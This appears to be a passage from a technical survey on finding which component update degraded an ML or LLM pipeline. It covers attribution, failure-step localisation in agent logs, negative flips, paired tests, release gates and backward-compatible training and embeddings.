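Researchers have tested every combination of components in small systems. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) replaced an agent's default modules, such as planning and reflection, with variants in every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 subsets of five components that developers add to agents. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, adding planning lowered accuracy by an average of 5.7 points, as measured by its Shapley value. The agent answered 24 of 100 questions correctly with all five components and 43 with only tool use, reasoning and reflection. A team that had added the components one at a time might have blamed the last one added.

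Replay also works on parts smaller than a model, such as individual lines of a prompt. Anthropic traced part of Claude Code's decline in April 2026 by removing prompt lines one at a time.

### Correcting one component by hand

Comparing versions identifies the change that did the damage, but a team may also want to know which component is most worth improving. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found a way to estimate this before anyone builds the improvement. They studied a system that writes captions for images using three components:

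1. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image.
2. A language model writes the 500 likeliest captions from those words, without seeing the image.
3. A reranker compares the captions with the image and picks the best one.

Paid online workers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8% satisfactory. In other tasks, workers corrected the output of one component, for instance by adding or removing objects in the detector's list. The researchers fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components and had workers rate the new captions.

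Correcting the detector improved the system by 18%, correcting the language model by 3% and correcting the reranker by 27%. The designers had assumed that the detector mattered more than the reranker.

Some corrections made captions worse. In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead. In another case, all three components contributed to a caption that mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector gave "blender" a low score, the language model built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence. Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations of corrections as well as single ones.

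The support company could do the same on a few hundred tickets by having staff correct the new classifier's decisions and measuring how much the pipeline's success rate rises. This requires an interface that people can read, because nobody could correct a list of several thousand activations by hand.

### Searching the records of past runs

Often a team has changed many things at once, including libraries, settings and data, and can't run every combination. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) introduces MLDebugger, which selects the combinations to run. It starts from provenance, a record of the settings, data and software versions behind each past run. The user sets a threshold that determines whether each run counts as a success or a failure.

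The method fits a decision tree to these records and looks for a set of conditions under which every run failed. It then tries to disprove that these conditions cause the failure by running new combinations that meet them and vary everything else. If any of these runs succeeds, the method fits a new tree and tests the next set of conditions.

In the paper's example, a run succeeds if it scores at least 0.6. The first three runs are in the records, and MLDebugger adds the rest:

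| Run | Dataset | Learning method | Library version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Iris | Logistic regression | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Recorded | Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Recorded | Iris | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| New | Digits | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| New | Digits | Gradient boosting | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| New | Digits | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| New | Iris | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.1 |

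MLDebugger reports library version 2.0 as the cause of the failure. Gradient boosting was also a possible cause, because the only recorded run that used it failed, but it succeeds with the older library. The other learning methods also fail with version 2.0.

Lourenço and colleagues tested MLDebugger on pipelines built for three data-science competitions and compared it with two methods that explain existing records. When MLDebugger could run until it found a cause, it always found a true one and reported no false ones. It made mistakes when it could run only a few new combinations. The other two methods did worse, even when they received the runs MLDebugger had generated.

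The threshold for failure can change which component is identified as the cause. In the ticket example, if the company counts anything below 80% as a failure, only the combination of both new models fails, so the cause is the pair. If the threshold is 85%, the new classifier is the cause by itself. If it is 90%, each new model is a separate cause. Shapley shares avoid this problem because they use the size of the drop instead of a threshold.

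### When nobody can replay the old version

Once a provider has retired a model, an operator may have only records from before and after the change. Budhathoki and colleagues developed a method that uses such records to answer business questions, such as why a retailer's average stock fell. It starts from a causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which others. Each variable has a mechanism, its probability distribution given its direct causes. The method estimates every mechanism from the old records and again from the new ones, then swaps old mechanisms for new ones in the calculation, much as replay swaps old models for new ones in the pipeline.

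Suppose the share of tickets that the classifier flags has risen from 18% to 29.8%. Labelled samples show that urgent tickets have gone from 10% to 15% of the total. The classifier now flags 95% of urgent tickets and 18.3% of routine ones, up from 90% and 10%. The company can calculate the flagged share for combinations that never occurred:

| | Old flagging rates | New flagging rates |
|---|---|---|
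| 10% of tickets urgent | 18% | 26% |
| 15% of tickets urgent | 22% | 29.8% |

The Shapley shares of the 11.8-point rise are 7.9 points for the classifier and 3.9 for the tickets. The company can calculate these shares without running the old classifier, but it needs labels from both periods.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to changes in a model's performance. Some mechanisms can change a lot without affecting performance, while small changes in others can affect it greatly. To estimate performance when only some mechanisms have changed, the method reweights the old labelled examples. If a kind of case would be three times as common, each old example of it counts three times. The weights come from classifiers trained to tell old data from new.

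In one test, researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using patients from hospitals in the Midwestern United States, then tested it on 250 patients from the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew age was part of the problem. The model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of the increase (29.5%) to the age difference. Adding data on older Midwestern patients and retraining reduced the performance gap by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients, with or without the Midwestern data.

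The model whose performance changes must itself stay fixed. The method therefore suits a downstream model that nobody has touched, with the upstream model as one of the mechanisms that produce its inputs. It rests on several assumptions:

- The causal graph is correct. The same data can support different answers under different graphs. In a pipeline, the code shows which output feeds which component, so this is easier to satisfy than in medicine.
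- The records include every relevant variable. A product launch that nobody recorded could change both what customers write and what counts as a good reply.
- Each mechanism can change without altering the others.
- Everything that occurs in the new data also occurred in the old data. A category that the update added has no old examples to reweight.

The estimates also depend on how well the operator models each mechanism. In simulations by Budhathoki and colleagues, linear regression closely estimated the true shares from 500 records when the true relations were linear. Boosted trees, which can also fit nonlinear relations, were less accurate, and their errors grew with the size of the change. Random variation can make two estimates of the same mechanism differ, so an unchanged component can receive a nonzero share. The researchers therefore first test whether each mechanism has changed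 and assign a share of zero where the test detects no change.

In a pipeline of language-model agents, the recorded variables are long texts, so their distributions are much harder to estimate. Researchers have instead tried to find the mistake by reading the log of each failed run.

### Locating the faulty step in an agent's run

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines a decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

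GPT-4o identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but succeeded in only 14.2% of runs, compared with an average of 11.6% for random guessing. Its accuracy was close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

The mistake that causes a failure often looks less suspicious than its consequences. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then makes several failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to flag the later steps. The paper's method, SOAP, scores the steps using a language model's internal activations, then passes part of each step's score back to the earlier steps it seems to depend on.

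Missing inputs also cause attribution errors. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete inputs and systems that can be rerun. Given the complete record and the correct answer to the task, an agent that searched the logs found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases. It found 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the system description. Letting it rerun parts of the system to test possible causes raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

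In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rank the steps of a run by their wording. They tested it on TraceElephant, on 126 Who&When failures from the CatchBench benchmark, and on the much larger Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. The table shows how often each method found the exact step that caused the failure without being given the task's correct answer. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from *AgenTracer* (2025).

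| Method | Failures | Origin of the errors | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of three methods (2025) | Who&When, generated and hand-built systems | Natural | 16.6%, 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Same | Natural | 25.9%, 6.9% |
| SOAP (October 2026) | Half of each group | Natural | 47.6%, 34.5% |
| Agent that can rerun the system (April 2026) | TraceElephant | Natural | 27.6% |
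| RecordRoute (November 2026) | TraceElephant | Natural | 27.1% |
| RecordRoute | CatchBench | Natural | 37.5% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, text only | Inserted | 90.9% |

The last figure is a poor guide to real failures. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that inserted errors leave traces that have little to do with the mistake. In one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error, so always choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Models fine-tuned on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. On a different benchmark, a classifier that read only the words of the current step found 66% of inserted errors but 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of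 natural ones.

RecordRoute also transfers poorly to unfamiliar systems. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent frameworks they had left out of its training, it found 49% of the errors, about the same as always choosing the last step. It is more useful for narrowing the search. On CatchBench, the right step was among its top three choices 78% of the time.

The labels depend on how responsibility is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the rule in Who&When, the first agent made the decisive error if correcting its step would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. Sometimes no agent is to blame. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

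Even a perfect method of this kind would not show which update made a pipeline worse, because many failures predate the update. In the ticket example, the pipeline failed on 10% of tickets before the changes and 22% afterwards, so nearly half of the current failures could be tickets it already got wrong. The company should start with the negative flips, which are the tickets the pipeline got right before the changes and gets wrong now.

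A team can compare how often each component is blamed for failures before and after the update. These totals are more reliable than verdicts on individual runs. For the hand-built system in Who&When, all three methods using GPT-4o correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

### What replay leaves uncertain

Random outputs complicate replay. Suppose the pipeline handles a certain ticket correctly 70% of the time, whichever classifier it uses. If it fails once and the company replays the ticket with the old classifier, the replay will probably succeed, and the new classifier will seem to have caused the failure. The company has to replay the ticket several times with each version before it can compare them.

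Retiring a model may make some combinations impossible to test, depending on the model's place in the pipeline. If the old classifier is gone but the company saved its decisions, the company can still pass those decisions to the new drafting model and measure the 89%. If the old drafting model is gone, the company has no saved replies from it for the refund disputes that only the new classifier sends to drafting. The company then can't measure the 84%, so it can't separate the interaction from the classifier's own effect.

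The world outside the pipeline can change too. An agent that searches the web today will find different pages than it did last month, so the logs need to include what each tool returned. Replaying old tickets also doesn't show how the versions handle new kinds. If the company suspects the tickets have changed, it can treat them as a third component and run all four combinations of models on both old and new tickets.

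### Keeping some traffic on the old version

A holdback avoids several of these problems by keeping a small, randomly chosen share of live traffic on the old version after an update. Both groups are then subject to the same season, product launches and changes in outside tools. Suppose that in the month of an update, the success rate falls from 90% to 75% for tickets on the new version and from 90% to 87% for held-back tickets. Three points of the 15-point fall come from something outside the update, and the other 12 come from the update.

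The company keeps 5% of its 10,000 daily tickets, or 500 a day, on the old version. If staff check the outcome of every ticket, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.4 points after one day. A 12-point loss would be detectable by then, but a 1-point loss would take about eight days to reach two standard errors. If staff can check only some of the tickets, they should check all those on the old version first, because the smaller group causes most of the uncertainty.

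A single holdback measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the two groups. To separate the classifier's effect from the drafting model's, the company can either create a group for each of the four combinations in the replay table or release the two models a few weeks apart. It should also assign groups by customer rather than by ticket, so that a conversation doesn't switch versions halfway.

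The groups can still affect each other. If the new classifier sends 800 extra tickets a day to staff, customers in both groups wait longer for an answer. The old version's results then get worse too, so the comparison understates the harm. A holdback can last only as long as the old version is available, which for a hosted model means until the provider shuts it down. The company also has to set up the holdback before the update, when nobody knows whether anything will go wrong.

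## Testing and training new versions for compatibility

Rolling back a model repairs the pipeline only after customers have received bad answers. An operator that controls when an update takes effect, for instance by pinning the model version, can test the new version first and reject it if it fails. Developers who train their own models can also train the new version to stay correct on inputs the old one handled correctly.

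### What a rise in accuracy can hide

Suppose the company tests a new version of the model that sorts tickets into billing, technical and other. The old version was right on 90% of the test tickets and the new one is right on 92%. Negative flips could make up anywhere from 0% to 8% of the tickets. The share is 0% if the new version keeps every correct answer and adds another 2%, and 8% if it fixes all of the old version's errors but makes all of its own on tickets the old version got right.

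The company has to compare the versions ticket by ticket to find out which is closer to the truth. Suppose it does so on 1,000 labelled tickets:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 60 gains and 40 losses:

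statistic = (gains − losses)²/(gains + losses) = (60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4.0

If gains and losses were equally likely, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the gain is significant at the 5% level by this test. The result is borderline, because an exact calculation gives a p-value of 5.7%, just above the cutoff. With a separate sample of 1,000 tickets for each version, the same gain would be far from significant. Soto Valero recommends paired tests as a condition for every model upgrade.

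However, 40 tickets that used to work now fail. In live traffic, that would be about 400 tickets a day. An update with 20 gains and no losses would have the same accuracy. The company therefore needs a separate limit on losses, and should read the 40 tickets to see whether they have something in common.

Researchers report losses in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that change from right to wrong, which is 4% here. Sheng and Lu divide the number of these flips by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%. The two rates differ much more when the old version was often wrong.

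### Why updates lose compatibility

Retraining alone can cause negative flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4%. If those differences were split evenly between gains and losses, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong.

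In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) found the same with a much simpler credit-risk classifier. Their first score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps (860/900, or 96%, in the ticket example). Their second is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made (40/80, or 50%). When they retrained the credit classifier on the same data with a different random seed, these scores averaged 94.5% and 78.3%, so more than a fifth of the errors were new. About 40% of the test cases flipped in at least one of the pairs of versions they trained.

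They then studied a common kind of update, in which a team adds a large amount of cheaper, less reliable training data. One experiment used a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, and they reversed up to half of the labels on comedy reviews in its training data. At a noise level of 47%, the new version was more accurate than the old one on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies, so a team that checked accuracy only for each class would have missed the decline. Comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when the labels were clean.

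Their last experiment simulated a pipeline in which a model reads the characters on receipts and a downstream rule looks for known fake company names such as "Nlke". The researchers retrained the model on five times as much data, with some labels swapped between characters that look alike. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Assuming that the model's errors on different characters are independent, they estimated that the chance of misreading "Nlke", and so missing the fraud, rose from 55% to 86%.

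These models are old and small by today's standards, and the researchers added the noise themselves. The results explain how compatibility can fail but not how often it fails in current systems.

### Regression tests for prompts

Software teams use regression tests to check that an update has not broken something that used to work. One failed test normally means a bug. But almost every update to a learned model makes it fail some cases it used to get right, so a rule that blocks a release after one failure would block nearly every release.

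*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested five GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, with four prompts for detecting toxic comments. It treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the combinations where accuracy improved, at least one prediction still got worse.

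The best prompt also changed. On a set of general online comments, a detailed instruction scored 92.8% with the June 2023 model and a prompt with two examples scored 77.4%. With the September model, the detailed instruction fell to 73.3% and the prompt with examples rose to 82.0%. But only 41 of these 1,000 comments were toxic, so accuracy on this dataset mostly measures how often a model wrongly labels non-toxic comments as toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model with any prompt.

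Ma and colleagues recommend three practices that don't depend on the particular models. Teams should store each prompt's version with the model's version, because a prompt that one update made worse may become the best again after a later one. They should allow for random variation between runs. They should also set pass marks for slices, which are groups of similar cases, instead of for single cases or the whole test set. On discussions from GitHub, 90% of the newly wrong predictions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data.

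Each slice needs enough cases for a test to detect a regression. Even if every change in a slice is a loss, an exact paired test needs at least six changes to reach the 5% level. On a slice of 20 fraud reports, the new version could do worse on five and better on none without a significant result.

### Contracts and release gates

*Test Before You Deploy* turns such tests into a release procedure. The operator writes a behavioural contract, a list of measurable requirements that every version must meet, and a release gate blocks any version that fails one. The paper's example is a coding assistant. More than 95% of its database code must pass a set of tests, all of its structured output must have the right format, and none of its code may fail a security check.

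A contract for the ticket classifier might require that:

- it flags at least 90% of urgent tickets;
- it flags no more than 2,000 of 10,000 tickets;
- it gets no more than 1% of the tickets that the old version handled correctly wrong.

The gate would have blocked the new classifier from the earlier paired run. The classifier meets the first requirement by flagging 95% of urgent tickets, but it fails the second by flagging 2,600 tickets. It also fails the third because, of 9,000 tickets, it gets 1,050 (12%) wrong that the old classifier got right.

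There is little evidence that the procedure works. The researchers manually ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Authentication and database code stayed fairly stable, but structured output varied between models. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra metadata. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which the researchers interpret as a possible silent update. Since repeated runs of the same prompt also varied, the failure could have been due to chance. The researchers did not try the gate on a working pipeline.

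They also chose their pass marks by intuition and describe setting them properly as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is sample size. If a prompt passes five runs out of five, its true pass rate could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is above 95% takes 59 passes in a row, and no number of passes can prove it is 100%.

### Choosing which cases to check

Running two versions on thousands of stored cases is usually cheap compared with having people check the answers. Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, therefore rank unlabelled cases so that people find the negative flips early. Their method combines four signals:

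- how close the case is to a known negative flip in a small labelled set;
- how much the predicted probability changed;
- whether the decision changed, or came close to changing;
- how much the most similar training examples changed.

RiskBlend weights each signal by how well that signal finds flips in the labelled set. The researchers tested it on four datasets with five kinds of classifier, four kinds of simulated update and 15 random seeds, for a total of 1,200 runs. They scored each ranking by how early the flips appear, where random order scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking close to 1. RiskBlend averaged between 0.86 and 0.96 on the four datasets and beat the other methods in all 80 combinations of dataset, classifier and update. DeepGini, which ranks cases by the new version's uncertainty, averaged 0.13 to 0.22 lower.

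A much simpler method, which starts with the cases where the versions disagree and checks them in random order, might do nearly as well. These were all two-class tasks, where a negative flip always changes the decision, so those cases include every negative flip. In the ticket classifier's paired run, the versions disagreed on 1,400 of 10,000 tickets, and this method would score 0.93. The study didn't test it, and the rival methods it did test used only the new version, so they couldn't use the disagreements. The third signal was also the only one whose removal caused a large loss on every dataset. Removing the second slightly improved the results.

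Disagreement is less useful for language models, because two correct programs or replies can be worded differently. Sheng and Lu tested whether other signals could predict negative flips and found none that worked for every task and update. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence ranked flips well (AUC 0.82 to 0.85) when they used labels to select only the questions the old model had answered correctly. Without labels, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63.

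They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some flips but loses some of the new model's improvements, and it requires keeping both models running. Only one of the three examples they describe had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points (about three problems) on a set of 164 programming problems.

### Training the new version to keep old successes

Yan and colleagues use the term positive-congruent training for any method that reduces both errors and negative flips. Their own method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training loss whenever the new model's output differs from the old model's:

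loss = usual loss + Σ weight × (distance between new and old outputs)

In their main experiments, the weight is 1 for examples that the old model got wrong and 6 for those it got right. The new model therefore has most reason to copy the old one where the old one was correct. The table shows the results on ImageNet:

| Update | Negative flips, without and with the method | New model's error, without and with the method |
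|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 6.44%, 2.35% | 30.29%, 30.47% |
| Larger model | 4.89%, 2.92% | 25.85%, 26.53% |
| Larger model and more training data | 3.56%, 2.44% | 23.81%, 27.90% |

The compatibility method barely lowered accuracy when the two models were alike, but lowered it by about four points when the new one was much better. The much better model corrected about 15% of all cases without the method and only about 10% with it. The method prevented roughly one new error for every four or five corrections lost.

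Averaging the outputs of several models also reduces flips, because it evens out the random differences between training runs. With 16 models in each version, the flip rate fell to 1.70% and accuracy improved, but running the system took about 16 times as much computation. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) averages the weights of several new models into one model, and reports that this reduces flips as much as averaging their outputs.

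Adding classes is a harder kind of update, because the new classes compete with the old ones for the same cases. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, give the new classes an artificial head start during training, so the model has to learn to recognise the old classes more firmly. They remove the head start afterwards. To limit the loss of accuracy on the new classes, the model also learns from a second new model trained in the ordinary way. Negative flips fell from 14.04% to 9.26% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and from 9.15% to 6.09% on ImageNet.

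Overall error barely changed, but the new classes probably got worse on CIFAR-100, where error on the old classes fell by 6 points and overall error fell by only 0.6. That would be a bad result for a company that updated its classifier to recognise a new kind of ticket.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. They studied teams that fine-tune an adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each task and have to retrain every adapter when the base model changes. MUSCLE then trains the new adapter further, pulling it towards the ordinary new version where it predicts the next token correctly and towards the old version where it is wrong. In the table, HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

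| Update and test | Accuracy of old, new and compatible versions | Negative flips, without and with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 72.7%, 72.9%, 79.5% | 10.3%, 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, HellaSwag | 69.8%, 78.0%, 77.9% | 3.1%, 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, GSM8K | 30.0%, 48.2%, 50.7% | 5.9%, 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4%, 30.0%, 27.0% | 2.0%, 2.0% |

In the first row, accuracy rose by 0.2 points even though one answer in ten went from right to wrong. MUSCLE cut these flips by 40%, though more than half of that reduction is roughly what the higher accuracy alone would produce. Results were mixed when the new model was much better than the old one. From Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, MUSCLE reduced flips and raised accuracy on GSM8K, but flips rose slightly on HellaSwag. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, where the old model solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, MUSCLE lowered accuracy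 by 3 points and barely changed the flips.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count changes from one wrong answer to another. These changes don't affect accuracy, but they can break a downstream component that has learned to correct a particular error.

All these methods need access to a model's training. Customers of a hosted model usually can't retrain a new version to match the old one, so they have to rely on tests and on changes to their own prompts and code.

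### Why a new embedding model invalidates a search index

Many pipelines search documents by meaning. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and the pipeline stores these lists in an index. When a customer asks a question, the same model turns the question into a list, and the pipeline looks for the documents whose lists are closest to it.

This works only if the same model produced both sets of numbers. Suppose the old model represents refund questions as (1, 0) and login questions as (0, 1), while the new model does the reverse. Both models separate the two subjects perfectly. If the company updates the model but keeps the old index, a question about refunds will retrieve documents about logins, without raising an error if both models produce lists of the same length.

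The simplest remedy is backfilling, or running every stored document through the new model. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong et al., 2020) proposes avoiding this by training the new model so that its embeddings are directly comparable with the old ones. The paper reports that this did not sacrifice accuracy in face recognition.

Later work is less optimistic. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) argues that compatible models become worse at telling items apart because they have to match the old model's imperfect embeddings. *BT²* (2022) says it may be impossible to make a model compatible without making it worse than it could otherwise be. For example, if the old model placed refunds and chargebacks at the same point, a new model that has to keep both near that point can't move them far apart.

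Another option is to leave the new model unchanged and learn a separate conversion between the old and new embeddings, as activation realignment does for probes. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a recruitment system whose downstream models had to be retrained for every new embedding version, so a migration could take months or even quarters. A linear conversion from new embeddings to old ones let those models keep working, and tests on live users found no loss in the system's metrics. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) warns that such conversions can discard the new model's improvements.

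A conversion can also be a temporary measure. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites a method that converts each new query to the old format in under 10 microseconds and retrieves 95% to 99% as many relevant documents as full backfilling would. But the paper concludes that if a company intends to finish moving to the new model, reusing the old index only postpones the cost of backfilling.

During a gradual backfill, the index contains both old and new embeddings. One method first converts every old embedding to the new format, then gradually replaces the converted embeddings with ones computed by the new model. As *PoTAS* (2026) notes, the new model can't answer any queries until the conversion is complete. PoTAS instead uses a form of calibration transfer, adjusting the similarity scores so that results from both parts of the index can be ranked together.

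Even a complete backfill can cause negative flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts them query by query when an independently trained retriever replaces an old one. The similarity score below which documents are ignored may also need to change.

### How much an end-to-end test can prove

The most direct check is to run the whole pipeline with the new version and see whether the final results are right. But a low failure rate takes many cases to establish. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect test:

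n ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that the pipeline fails on fewer than 0.1% of tickets, the company needs to test about 3,000 tickets without a single failure. If one fails, the company needs about 4,700 in total. Near-duplicate tickets add less evidence because they tend to pass or fail together.

The result applies only to the combination of versions the company tested. If the classifier, the retriever and the drafting model each have two versions, there are eight combinations, and testing them all would take 24,000 cases. Staff would need 1,200 hours to check these at three minutes each. The company can reduce this work by releasing one update at a time, so that the pipeline passes through only four of the eight combinations. But if it later has to roll back the first update and keep the other two, it will be running an untested combination.

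An overall failure rate is also a poor measure of failures in rare cases. If 1% of tickets are fraud reports, the 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 pass, the true failure rate for fraud reports could be almost 10%.

### What component tests still do better

A component test can consist entirely of fraud reports, say 3,000 of them, because it doesn't have to resemble normal traffic. It can also detect errors that other parts of the pipeline usually correct. Suppose the retriever's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, but the drafting model recovers from nine out of ten retriever errors. The pipeline's failure rate then rises by only 0.2 points, say from 5% to 5.2%. If each version is tested on a separate sample, detecting the increase at two standard errors takes about 600 cases per version when testing the retriever and about 97,000 when testing the pipeline. The retriever's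 errors would cause more pipeline failures if the company later chose a drafting model that recovers less often.

Component tests are also easier to interpret, because a failure points to one part and random variation in the other parts can't affect the result. Ordinary code around a model, such as a parser, can have unit tests.

But testing the retriever alone can't reveal a self-defeating improvement, because the retriever does improve on its own test. A check that takes less work than a full end-to-end test is to save the new version's outputs and run only the next component on them. For the ticket classifier, this means giving the drafting model the tickets that only the new version lets through and having staff check the replies. In the earlier example, where two updates together did more harm than either did alone, this check would have exposed the bad replies to refund disputes before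 any customer saw them.
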